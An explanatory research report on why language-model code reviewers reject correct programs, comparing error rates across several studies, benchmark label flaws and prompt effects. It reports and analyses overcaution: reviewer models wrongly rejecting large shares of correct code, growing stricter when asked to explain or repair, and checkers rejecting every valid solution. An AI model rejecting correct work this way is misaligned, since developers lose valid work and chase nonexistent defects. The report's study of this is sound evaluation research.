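# Why language-model reviewers reject correct code, what their explanations are worth, and what reduces the error

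## What a reviewer model is asked, and how its errors are counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use, looking for defects and checking that the code does what was requested. Developers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to comment on new code, and some automated pipelines accept or block a change based on a model's judgement.

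The simplest question put to a reviewer model is whether a program meets its written requirement. Language models often answer no when the program is correct. This is called over-rejection, or over-correction in some papers. A false rejection sends developers looking for a defect that does not exist, or causes a pipeline to try to repair code that already worked.

### The task

A reviewer model is a language model that receives a program and a requirement, which describes in ordinary language what the code must do. The model gets no tests and cannot run anything. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and, if the prompt asks for one, a rationale explaining the verdict. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, also withheld any known correct solution from the models they tested. Showing one would have made the job much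 easier, but a person reviewing new code has no such solution.

Much of the evidence on over-rejection comes from two studies by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen of the University of Sydney. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) tested three commercial models on only correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) added faulty programs and two openly available models. Jin and Chen's prompt tells the model to act as a senior software engineer, gives it the requirement and the function, and asks whether the code satisfies the requirement. Of its three versions, the Direct prompt asks for only a verdict, the Explain prompt asks for a verdict and a rationale, and the Full prompt asks for a verdict and then, if the answer is no, a rationale and a corrected program. The Full prompt also tells the model to ignore indentation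 errors and missing type hints.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the requirement reads "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list of integers", and the program is this:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The function is correct. An invented example of a wrong rejection is: "No. The function mishandles negative numbers. The remainder of −4 divided by 2 is not 0, so the code leaves −4 out of the sum." In Python that remainder is 0, and `sum_even([-4, 3])` correctly returns −4. The rationale names a mechanism and gives a counterexample, a specific input on which the output supposedly breaks the requirement. Running the function once on that input refutes it. Other wrong rejections are harder to settle. If the model had objected (also invented) that the function should raise an error for an empty list, running the code could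 not settle the question, because the requirement does not mention empty lists.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A program is correct or faulty, and the verdict is yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. The abbreviations follow Jin and Chen's 2026 study.

| | Verdict: yes | Verdict: no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | right acceptance (TP, true positive) | wrong rejection (FN, false negative) |
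| Faulty program | wrong acceptance (FP, false positive) | right rejection (TN, true negative) |

Two rates follow from the counts:

false rejection rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the model rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that it accepts. If a model rejects 30 of 100 correct programs and accepts 5 of 100 faulty ones, the rates are 30% and 5%.

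The false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate each mean little without the other. A model that rejected every program would never accept a faulty one, but its false rejection rate would be 100%. The decision threshold, which is how likely a fault must seem before the model rejects a program, determines where the model falls between rejecting everything and accepting everything. Changing the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, but it may not make the model any better at telling good code from bad.

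Developers usually care about a third quantity, the share of rejections that are wrong, and this depends on how much of the incoming code is correct. Write *c* for the correct share of the code, *r* for the false rejection rate and *a* for the false acceptance rate. Then

share of rejections that are wrong = *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose a model rejects 25% of correct programs (*r*) and accepts 5% of faulty ones (*a*). When half the programs are correct, about 21% of its rejections are wrong. When nine in ten are correct, about 70% are wrong, even though the model is the same. A test set with one faulty program for every correct one therefore makes a rejection look more reliable than it would be in a codebase where most changes are correct.

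The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" vary between papers. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class, so a wrong rejection is a false negative in their tables, and Crupi and colleagues do the same. Work on finding bugs usually treats the defect as the positive class, so flagging correct code is a false positive. *SemGuard* (2025) describes a checker that interrupts a model while it is writing code, and its "false-positive rate" covers acceptable fragments that the checker flagged. A low false positive rate can therefore mean either that few faulty programs were accepted or that few correct ones were rejected, depending on the paper.

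The 2025 study by Jin and Chen reports a different number again, the Requirement-Conformance Recognition Rate. It divides the number of right judgements by the number of correct programs. Since every program in that study was correct, the only right judgement was yes, and

recognition rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − false rejection rate

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has a recognition rate of 52.4% on one set of problems under the Direct prompt, so its false rejection rate there is 47.6%. The paper describes the recognition rate as a kind of accuracy, but it is measured only on correct programs, so a model that accepted every program would score 100%. A prompt that raises the recognition rate may have improved the model's judgement or only made the model more lenient.

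### The programs under review

For their 2026 study, Jin and Chen took more than 700 programming problems from three public collections. They paired each problem's requirement text with two programs, one correct and one faulty. The correct program is the reference solution that the collection supplies.

The best known of the three is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a short description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues created the faulty versions for *OctoPack* (2023) by adding one bug by hand to each solution, so that the code still ran but failed at least one test. The first problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its bug is a missing call to `abs`, the function that removes a minus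 sign. Without it, subtracting the larger number from the smaller gives a negative result, which is below any positive threshold, so the program reports a close pair even when there is none.

MBPP is larger and rougher, with 974 short Python problems written by crowd workers and three tests for each. Jin and Chen's error counts imply that they used between 513 and 533 of these problems, depending on the model, since 184 wrong rejections come to 35.9% for GPT-4o and 398 come to 74.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. According to *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (2025), some descriptions were ambiguous, so MBPP's creators also made a cleaned-up version of 427 problems. At least 86 of the problems Jin and Chen used must therefore be missing from it. To make the faulty programs, Jin and Chen joined buggy opening fragments from an existing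 corpus to the rest of the reference solution.

QuixBugs has 40 problems, each a function with a known defect, in Java and Python versions. *DebugRepair* (2026) notes that every Python defect has a one-line fix. The repaired function serves as the correct program and the original as the faulty one. With so few problems, a single verdict shifts a rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences on QuixBugs deserve little weight.

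Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, which holds 230 Java and 230 Python problems from real software projects. They had eight language models write solutions, added the human-written reference solutions, and then asked the same eight models to judge all 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The faults were the models' own mistakes rather than planted bugs, so the researchers used tests to determine which functions were faulty.

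### How anyone knows that the code is correct

In Jin and Chen's studies, a program counts as correct if a benchmark supplies it as the answer, and in the CoderEval study if it passes the tests. Neither is proof that the program is correct, so a reviewer model that rightly rejects a faulty program can be counted as wrong.

Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval's tests before relying on them. They first ran the benchmark's own reference solutions, and 20 of the Java ones and 39 of the Python ones failed. They then submitted functions with an empty body, which passed the tests of 9 more Java problems. Finally, they submitted functions that only returned a fixed value such as `null` or 0, and these passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. They removed every problem that failed a check, almost a fifth of the benchmark, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. These checks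 are crude, and a test suite that rejects an empty function may still pass one with a subtle error.

Reference solutions can be wrong even when they pass their tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, rewrote the HumanEval solutions, compared the outputs of the two versions, and found 18 defects in the originals, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were just slow. One of the ten, a function meant to check whether a date is valid, has a condition that mixes `and` with `or` without brackets. Python applies `and` first, so the function treats every date on the 31st as invalid, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests caught this. A reviewer model that rejected the function would be right, but its rejection would be counted as an error.

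That roughly limits how much of the measured error these defects can explain. If a model rejected all 15 of the solutions that fail on some input, for good reasons, they would add about 9 percentage points to its false rejection rate on HumanEval. Jin and Chen (2026) found that the lowest rate there for a model's unaided verdict was 23.2%, so the known defects in the reference solutions leave most of the over-rejection unexplained. Requirements with more than one reasonable reading may account for some of the rest.

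Weak tests matter more when they alone decide whether a program is labelled correct. When Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Roughly one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests was therefore faulty. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but it still passed every original test.

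Tests can also be too strict. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) mentions wrong test cases in several HumanEval and MBPP problems. The most thorough evidence concerns a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects and grades a proposed fix with tests taken from the project's own repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention.

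The tests for one problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour has run. In another problem, from the mathematics library sympy, the original fix dealt with three separate reports and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

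The 59.4% does not hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed problems are bound to be overrepresented among those. Even so, the audit implies about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The effect on a reviewer model's measured errors is the reverse of the date example. When the tests fail a correct fix, approving it counts as a wrong acceptance and rejecting it counts as correct, so the labels hide over-rejection.

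OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition, flagged 200 tasks. In one of them, two AI agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instruction.

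Such faults can distort a comparison more or less, depending on which programs they affect. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, built a set of Python problems, had a second person look for faults in each solution and its tests, and graded the same stored programs before and after the repairs. Of 1,890 labels, 170 (9.0%) changed, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall share of correct programs barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. These models were writing code, but evaluations of reviewer models depend on the same kind of label, and the average over many programs can look stable even when the ranking of the models is wrong.

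## How often correct code is rejected

Jin and Chen (2026) ran the verdict-only Direct prompt on five models. Each cell below lists the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate, in per cent.

| Reviewer model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 35.9 / 3.7 | 35.0 / about 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 25.6 / 8.5 | 34.7 / 10.3 | 25.0 / 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 40.0 / 5.0 |
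| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 74.7 / 3.6 | 52.5 / 27.5 |

In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the model rejected correct code more often than it accepted faulty code. The two rates were equal for Mistral Small on QuixBugs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of the 164 faulty ones. Their results differed on MBPP, where Claude rejected well over half of the reference solutions. All five models rejected more correct code on MBPP than on HumanEval. MBPP's descriptions are less precise, so some of those rejections may come from reasonable readings of ambiguous wording.

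Subtracting both error rates from 100 gives a rough score for how well a model separates correct programs from faulty ones. A perfect reviewer scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict or guesses at random scores 0. On HumanEval, GPT-4o and Claude score 71 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 26. On MBPP, Llama accepted only 3.6% of the faulty programs, but it scores about 22 because it also rejected 75% of the correct ones.

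### Reviewers that accept too much

Other studies found reviewers that accepted faulty code more often than they rejected correct code. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o, was the best of the eight judges that Crupi and colleagues tested. In Java, it accepted 72% of the correct functions but also 50% of the faulty ones, a separation score of 22. In Python, however, the same model with the same prompt rejected more than half of the correct functions. It accepted 46% of them and 35% of the faulty ones, for a score of 11.

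In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested mainly whether misleading comments and names sway a reviewer, but they first measured each model on programs without these additions. The programs were submissions to AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 beginner-level problems, each with one submission that had passed and one that had failed. Depending on the language, GPT-4o rejected 10 to 16% of the correct programs and accepted 37 to 44% of the faulty ones.

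GPT-4o was one of six models in that study, and four of the others were not lenient at all. These are the Python results, in per cent, with the separation score worked out from them:

| Reviewer model | False rejection | False acceptance | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 36.9 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.3 | 36.5 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.8 | 19.3 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.0 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
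| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 | 7.3 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separate good programs from bad about equally well, yet Claude rejected more than twice as many correct ones. Most of that gap is therefore a difference in decision threshold. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B also have similar scores but different proportions of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The balance of errors also varies among models that check mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of these models, reports that they lean towards accepting answers, but it includes a specialised model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

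### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash appear in both Jin and Chen's study and Moon's, and are among the lenient reviewers in Moon's. For both models, the false acceptance rate differs more between the studies than the false rejection rate. On Python, GPT-4o's false rejection rate falls from 26 to 36% on HumanEval and MBPP to 15% on the contest programs, while its false acceptance rate rises from 2 to 4% to 37%. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B rejects even more correct code on the contest problems, so those problems do not make every reviewer lenient.

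One possible cause is that HumanEval's planted bugs are easier to spot than the genuine mistakes in the contest programs and the CoderEval functions.

The CoderEval study provides some support for this. Crupi and colleagues took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that were correct and that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted, and used a tool to plant a random fault in each. Both models then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. Yet GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the naturally faulty Java functions. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because it started from functions that the model had already judged correctly. Some of the rejections may also have been unrelated to the planted fault, because the model also rejected many harmless rewrites of the same functions.

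The two studies also use different correct programs, and the CoderEval results are closer to Jin and Chen's when only human-written code is counted. Crupi and colleagues report a bias coefficient, which is a model's average verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the average test result on the same functions. All the human-written solutions they kept pass their tests, so the average test result for that code is 1 and the coefficient is the false rejection rate with a minus sign. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient on human-written Java is −0.47, so it rejected 47% of those solutions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 72% of the human-written Java solutions.

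GPT-4-turbo looks lenient on correct Java mainly because models wrote most of that code. It is harsher on human-written reference solutions, the kind of code Jin and Chen gave their reviewers. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code seems less natural to a language model. The gap could also come from difficulty, because correct model-written functions exist only for problems that some model solved, while the human-written set covers every problem, including the hard ones. Human authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because people also wrote the contest programs that GPT-4o mostly accepted.

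Missing context seems to matter less than one might expect. Many CoderEval functions rely on code from elsewhere in their project, and a reviewer could reasonably flag a call to a function that is not included in its prompt. Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems without such dependencies, and their findings did not change.

Contest problems also have more precise requirements. In one of Moon's examples, a group of people travels through six cities by train, bus, taxi, plane and ship. The problem gives the capacity of each vehicle, the length of each journey and the time between departures, and the task is to find the minimum total time. This leaves a reviewer much less room to invent a further condition than a one-sentence MBPP description does.

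The studies' prompts also differ. Under Moon's prompt and the one behind Crupi's main results, the model has to reason about the code before judging it. Jin and Chen's models give their verdict first, even when the prompt requires a rationale. Those rationale prompts sharply raise the false rejection rate for some models. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests stayed low under all of them. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 in Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 in Python.

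Agreement was low under every prompt, but the mix of errors changed with the prompt. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and then reason through them, its false rejection rate on the same Python programs rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, while its false acceptance rate fell from 36.5% to 30.3%.

None of these studies varied the faulty code, the correct code, the requirement and the prompt one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The most direct evidence, from planted faults and human-written Java, suggests that Jin and Chen's test sets make reviewers look better at catching faults, and stricter on correct code, than test sets of model-written code would.

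### Repeating the measurement

The false rejection rate can vary widely even when the model, the problems and the type of prompt stay the same. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 78 correct HumanEval programs (47.6%) in Jin and Chen's 2025 paper and 43 (26.2%) in their 2026 paper.

Random variation in the model's answers probably doesn't explain the drop on HumanEval, because the rejection rates on the other two collections hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 36.3% to 35.9% on MBPP and from 37.5% to 35.0% on QuixBugs, where the change amounts to one program. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the same pattern, dropping from 40.9% to 25.6% on HumanEval and shifting by less than three points on the others. For the 2026 study, Jin and Chen switched to the edition of HumanEval with planted bugs and assembled each function from its records. Different requirement text or a different way of assembling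 the functions could explain why both models' rates dropped, though this is a guess.

The 2026 paper also reports two sets of results for the Full prompt, one in its main comparison and one as the baseline for testing a remedy. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate is 36.0% in the first set and 46.0% in the second, while Gemini's is 34.1% and 25.0%. The two models are nearly tied in the first set, but Claude rejects almost twice as much correct code as Gemini in the second. GPT-4o's rates differ less, at 73.2% and 70.7%.

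If these are two runs of one experiment, a difference of less than about ten points between two models on HumanEval is weak evidence that they really differ. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, with a 95% margin of about seven points either way for 164 problems and a rate near 26%.

Crupi and colleagues tested stability more directly by rewriting correct functions without changing what they do. They turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped independent statements, renamed a variable or added a line with no effect. GPT-4-turbo had accepted all of the originals, but it rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half in both languages. The originals were not judged a second time, so the experiment cannot separate rejections caused by the rewrite from those that would have occurred anyway. Because the test started only with accepted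 functions, any instability could appear only as new rejections.

Prompt changes unrelated to the code can also affect a model's judgment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two candidates and added irrelevant cues to the prompt. When the task was to pick the correct unit test, distracting material cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

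Some models often fail to give a usable answer. One general-purpose Qwen model gave its choice in the required form only about 44% of the time. In the CoderEval study, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions. Counting missing verdicts as rejections gives a higher false rejection rate than leaving them out. This hardly matters for large commercial models. GPT-4-turbo failed to answer for only seven of 1,281 Python functions and answered for every Java function.

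### What the rates mean for a single rejection

If GPT-4o reviewed 100 programs, 90 of them correct, with its 2026 error rates on HumanEval, it would reject about 23.6 of the correct programs (26.2%) and about 9.8 of the 10 faulty ones (97.6%). Of these roughly 33 rejections, 71% would be wrong. With the 2025 false rejection rate of 47.6% and the same false acceptance rate, 81% would be wrong.

A more lenient reviewer's rejections are not necessarily more trustworthy. A reviewer with GPT-4o's error rates on the Python contest programs would reject about 13.8 of the 90 correct programs and 6.3 of the 10 faulty ones, so 69% of its rejections would be wrong. It raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer faults, so the share of its rejections that are wrong barely changes.

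The difference shows up in the approvals. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the matching formula. With *c* for the correct share of the code, *r* for the false rejection rate and *a* for the false acceptance rate, as before,

share of approvals that are right = *c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*)

About 0.4% of the approved programs are faulty with the HumanEval rates and 4.6% with the contest rates, compared with 10% of all programs before review. A strict reviewer of this kind is therefore most useful for its approvals. A developer could reasonably accept the programs it approves and recheck the ones it rejects. For even half of its rejections to be right with this mix of programs, its false rejection rate would have to fall to about 11%, which is lower than any verdict-only rate that Jin and Chen measured.

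### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, appears to be the newest model for which anyone has published a separate false rejection rate for yes-or-no verdicts on code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a larger share of correct programs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in Jin and Chen's 2025 study, a year earlier. The rate rose from 22.0% to 26.2% on HumanEval, from 43.1% to 58.5% on MBPP and from 20.0% to 40.0% on QuixBugs. The HumanEval figures are hard to compare because the edition changed, but GPT-4o and Gemini held steady on the other two collections, so the increase there is probably due to the change of Claude model. The 2025 study included no faulty programs, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude became a worse judge or only a stricter one.

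Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, judge code better than other models on some tests. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems, each pair containing one right answer and one wrong one. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 beat the non-reasoning models. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, also beat judges of up to 70 billion parameters that were trained specifically for the task.

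But the model has to pick one answer from each pair, so it never judges whether a single program is correct. A reviewer that found fault with every program could still score 100% if it rated the wrong answer in each pair lower. Jiang and colleagues also had models grade answers one at a time, but they used the grades to choose the better answer, so this doesn't give a false rejection rate either. Their results are evidence of better separation between correct and incorrect code, but they don't measure the threshold for rejecting code.

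The most recent study with separate figures for the two errors covers a related task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check solutions instead of judging the solutions directly. Each model worked as an agent that could use tools and test its checker before submitting it. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases from 222 tasks, including valid, wrong and deliberately deceptive solutions.

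Every model's checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Those written by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model and the highest scorer in the main comparison, accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones. Those written by GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, accepted 35.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 87.1% of the invalid ones. The newer model did better on both measures, so greater leniency alone does not explain its higher acceptance rate. On the 47 tasks that involved changes to real software projects, the 19 models' checkers accepted an average of only 40.2% of the valid solutions.

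When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its checkers accepted 2.8 percentage points more of the valid solutions but rejected 2.3 points fewer of the invalid ones. The checkers mostly became more lenient, with little improvement in telling valid solutions from invalid ones. The software that connects the model to its tools had a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9 on the separation measure in the common setup and 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

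These rates do not carry over directly to reviewer models. A single mistaken assumption in a checker can make it reject every valid solution to a task, whereas a reviewer model makes a new judgement on each program. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's checker omitted a permitted query from its list of allowed operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, checkers that rejected everything produced between 88% and 96% of the false rejections.

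## What happens when the model must explain and repair

A bare "no" doesn't tell a developer what to fix, so review tools usually ask the model for an explanation and often for a corrected version as well. Jin and Chen (2026) measured how these requests affect the verdict by giving the same programs to the same five models under the Direct, Explain and Full prompts.

### Three prompts, step by step

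All three prompts ask for the verdict first, and the Direct prompt ends there. The Explain prompt then asks for a short explanation of why the code does or does not meet the requirement.

The Full prompt has three numbered steps. In the first, the model answers only YES or NO. In the second, it must explain its answer by referring to particular lines, conditions or behaviours, and in the third it must repair the code. The second and third steps both begin with "If your answer was NO", so a model that answers YES is finished after one word.

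These are the results on HumanEval. Each cell gives the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate, in per cent.

| Reviewer model | Direct | Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
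| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

GPT-4o changed the most. It rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the Direct prompt, 96 under Explain and 120 under Full. It had accepted four faulty programs under Direct, but stopped accepting any with the longer prompts. On MBPP, its wrong rejections rose from 184 under Direct to 451 under Full, while its wrong acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

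Switching from the Direct prompt to the Explain prompt would be a poor trade in most codebases. If 900 of 1,000 incoming programs are correct and GPT-4o makes errors at its MBPP rates, the switch would add about 340 wrong rejections and catch about four more faulty programs.

Asking for an explanation raised the false rejection rate on all three collections only for GPT-4o and Llama. Gemini's rate changed by at most 2.5 points. Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs on every collection, with a drop of 13 points on MBPP, but it also accepted 24 faulty programs on HumanEval instead of 11. Claude rejected more correct programs on HumanEval, slightly fewer on MBPP and the same number on QuixBugs.

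Asking for a repair had a more uniform effect. Between the Explain and Full prompts, the false rejection rate rose on all three collections for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting about nine in ten correct programs. Gemini's increase is doubtful because, in the second of Jin and Chen's two sets of Full results, Gemini rejected slightly less correct code on each collection than it had under the Direct prompt.

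The 2025 study shows the same uneven pattern. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 47.6% to 78.0% to 89.0% across the three prompts. Jin and Chen write that the Full prompt lowers accuracy by roughly 20 to 40 points, but only GPT-4o lost that much. Gemini lost at most about six points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 11. On MBPP, Claude accepted 66.1% of correct programs when it had to explain itself, compared with 56.9% when it didn't.

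### Worse judgement or a stricter threshold

GPT-4o's separation score (100 minus both error rates) on HumanEval falls from 71 under Direct to 42 under Explain and 27 under Full. This could mean that GPT-4o gets worse at telling correct code from incorrect code when it has to explain, or only that it becomes too strict, since either change lowers the score.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse yes-or-no decisions, offers a way to separate the two. Imagine that each program arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that the reviewer rejects a program when the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty programs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

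d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of faulty programs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.5%) is about −2. A reviewer that cannot tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. A stricter threshold lowers both shares of accepted programs but leaves d′ unchanged.

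The threshold's position is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. It is 0 when the rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance are equal, and positive when the rate of wrong rejection is higher.

Jin and Chen do not calculate d′, so this report calculates it from their published HumanEval rates. Under the Direct prompt, GPT-4o accepted 73.8% of the correct programs (z = 0.64) and 2.4% of the faulty ones (z = −1.97), which gives a d′ of 2.6. Under the Explain prompt, it accepted 41.5% of the correct programs (z = −0.22) and none of the faulty ones. Because z(0) is infinite, analysts usually replace a count of zero with half a program. This gives a rate of 0.5/164 (z = −2.74) and a d′ of 2.5.

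Each cell below gives d′, then the position of the threshold.

| Reviewer model | Direct | Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 / 0.7 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 / 0.4 | 2.2 / 0.4 | 2.0 / 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 / 0.7 | 2.7 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 1.7 / 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 |

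When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, its threshold became much stricter but its d′ barely changed, so there was no sign that it had become worse at telling good code from bad. The same holds on the other two collections, where its d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.5 (MBPP) and from 1.7 to 1.8 (QuixBugs).

The lower d′ of 2.1 under the Full prompt depends on the value substituted for a false acceptance rate of zero, so it is weak evidence of worse judgement. If GPT-4o's true rate under that prompt were one in 10,000, its d′ would be 3.1. Because GPT-4o rejected all 164 faulty programs in the test set, the results cannot show whether its judgement was worse.

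Llama's d′ on HumanEval fell from 0.8 to 0.4, so it became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, as well as stricter. Under the Explain prompt it rejected 87% of the correct programs and 93% of the faulty ones, so its verdict carried very little information. The drop in d′ is uncertain because, with 164 programs of each kind, the margin of error on the change is about half a point either way. Llama's d′ also did not fall noticeably on the other two collections.

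All five models had a stricter threshold under the Full prompt than under the Direct one, but even the Direct thresholds were fairly strict. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 and a threshold halfway between the two groups would reject about 10% of the correct programs and accept about 10% of the faulty ones. Under the Direct prompt, GPT-4o and Claude rejected 26% of the correct programs and accepted 2% of the faulty ones.

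These calculations assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and there are too few data points to confirm this. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides some support for using the method on language models. It applied the method to models that had to tell AI-written text from human text, and changed conditions that should affect only a model's leaning towards one answer, such as the stated share of AI-written texts. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons, while d′ did so in three, with an average change of 0.10.

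If changing the prompt mainly shifts the model's threshold for rejecting code, no prompt is best for every purpose. Someone checking code for a medical device may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed fault, but most other developers would not. Jin and Chen reach a similar conclusion from the raw error rates, and recommend treating prompt design as a way to control bias rather than a guaranteed way to improve accuracy.

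### The verdict comes before the explanation

Jin and Chen (2025) blame the added reasoning and correction steps. They argue that requiring a model to justify its answer and then patch the code leads it to assume that defects exist. They find this surprising because research on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, has generally found that reasoning helps.

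The order of the steps makes that account hard to accept as it stands. A language model writes its output one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on the text before it. The Explain and Full prompts both ask for the verdict first. A model without hidden reasoning therefore writes "no" before it writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the "no".

When the model answers, only the prompt differs between the conditions, so reading that it will have to explain or repair changes its answer. This argument applies to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama, provided that they answered before explaining or repairing, as requested. It is less certain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an optional mode that lets it reason before it answers.

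For the same reason, the results do not contradict research on chain-of-thought prompting. Jin and Chen cite an earlier system, CodeJudge, to support their multi-step design, but CodeJudge has the model analyse the code before giving its verdict.

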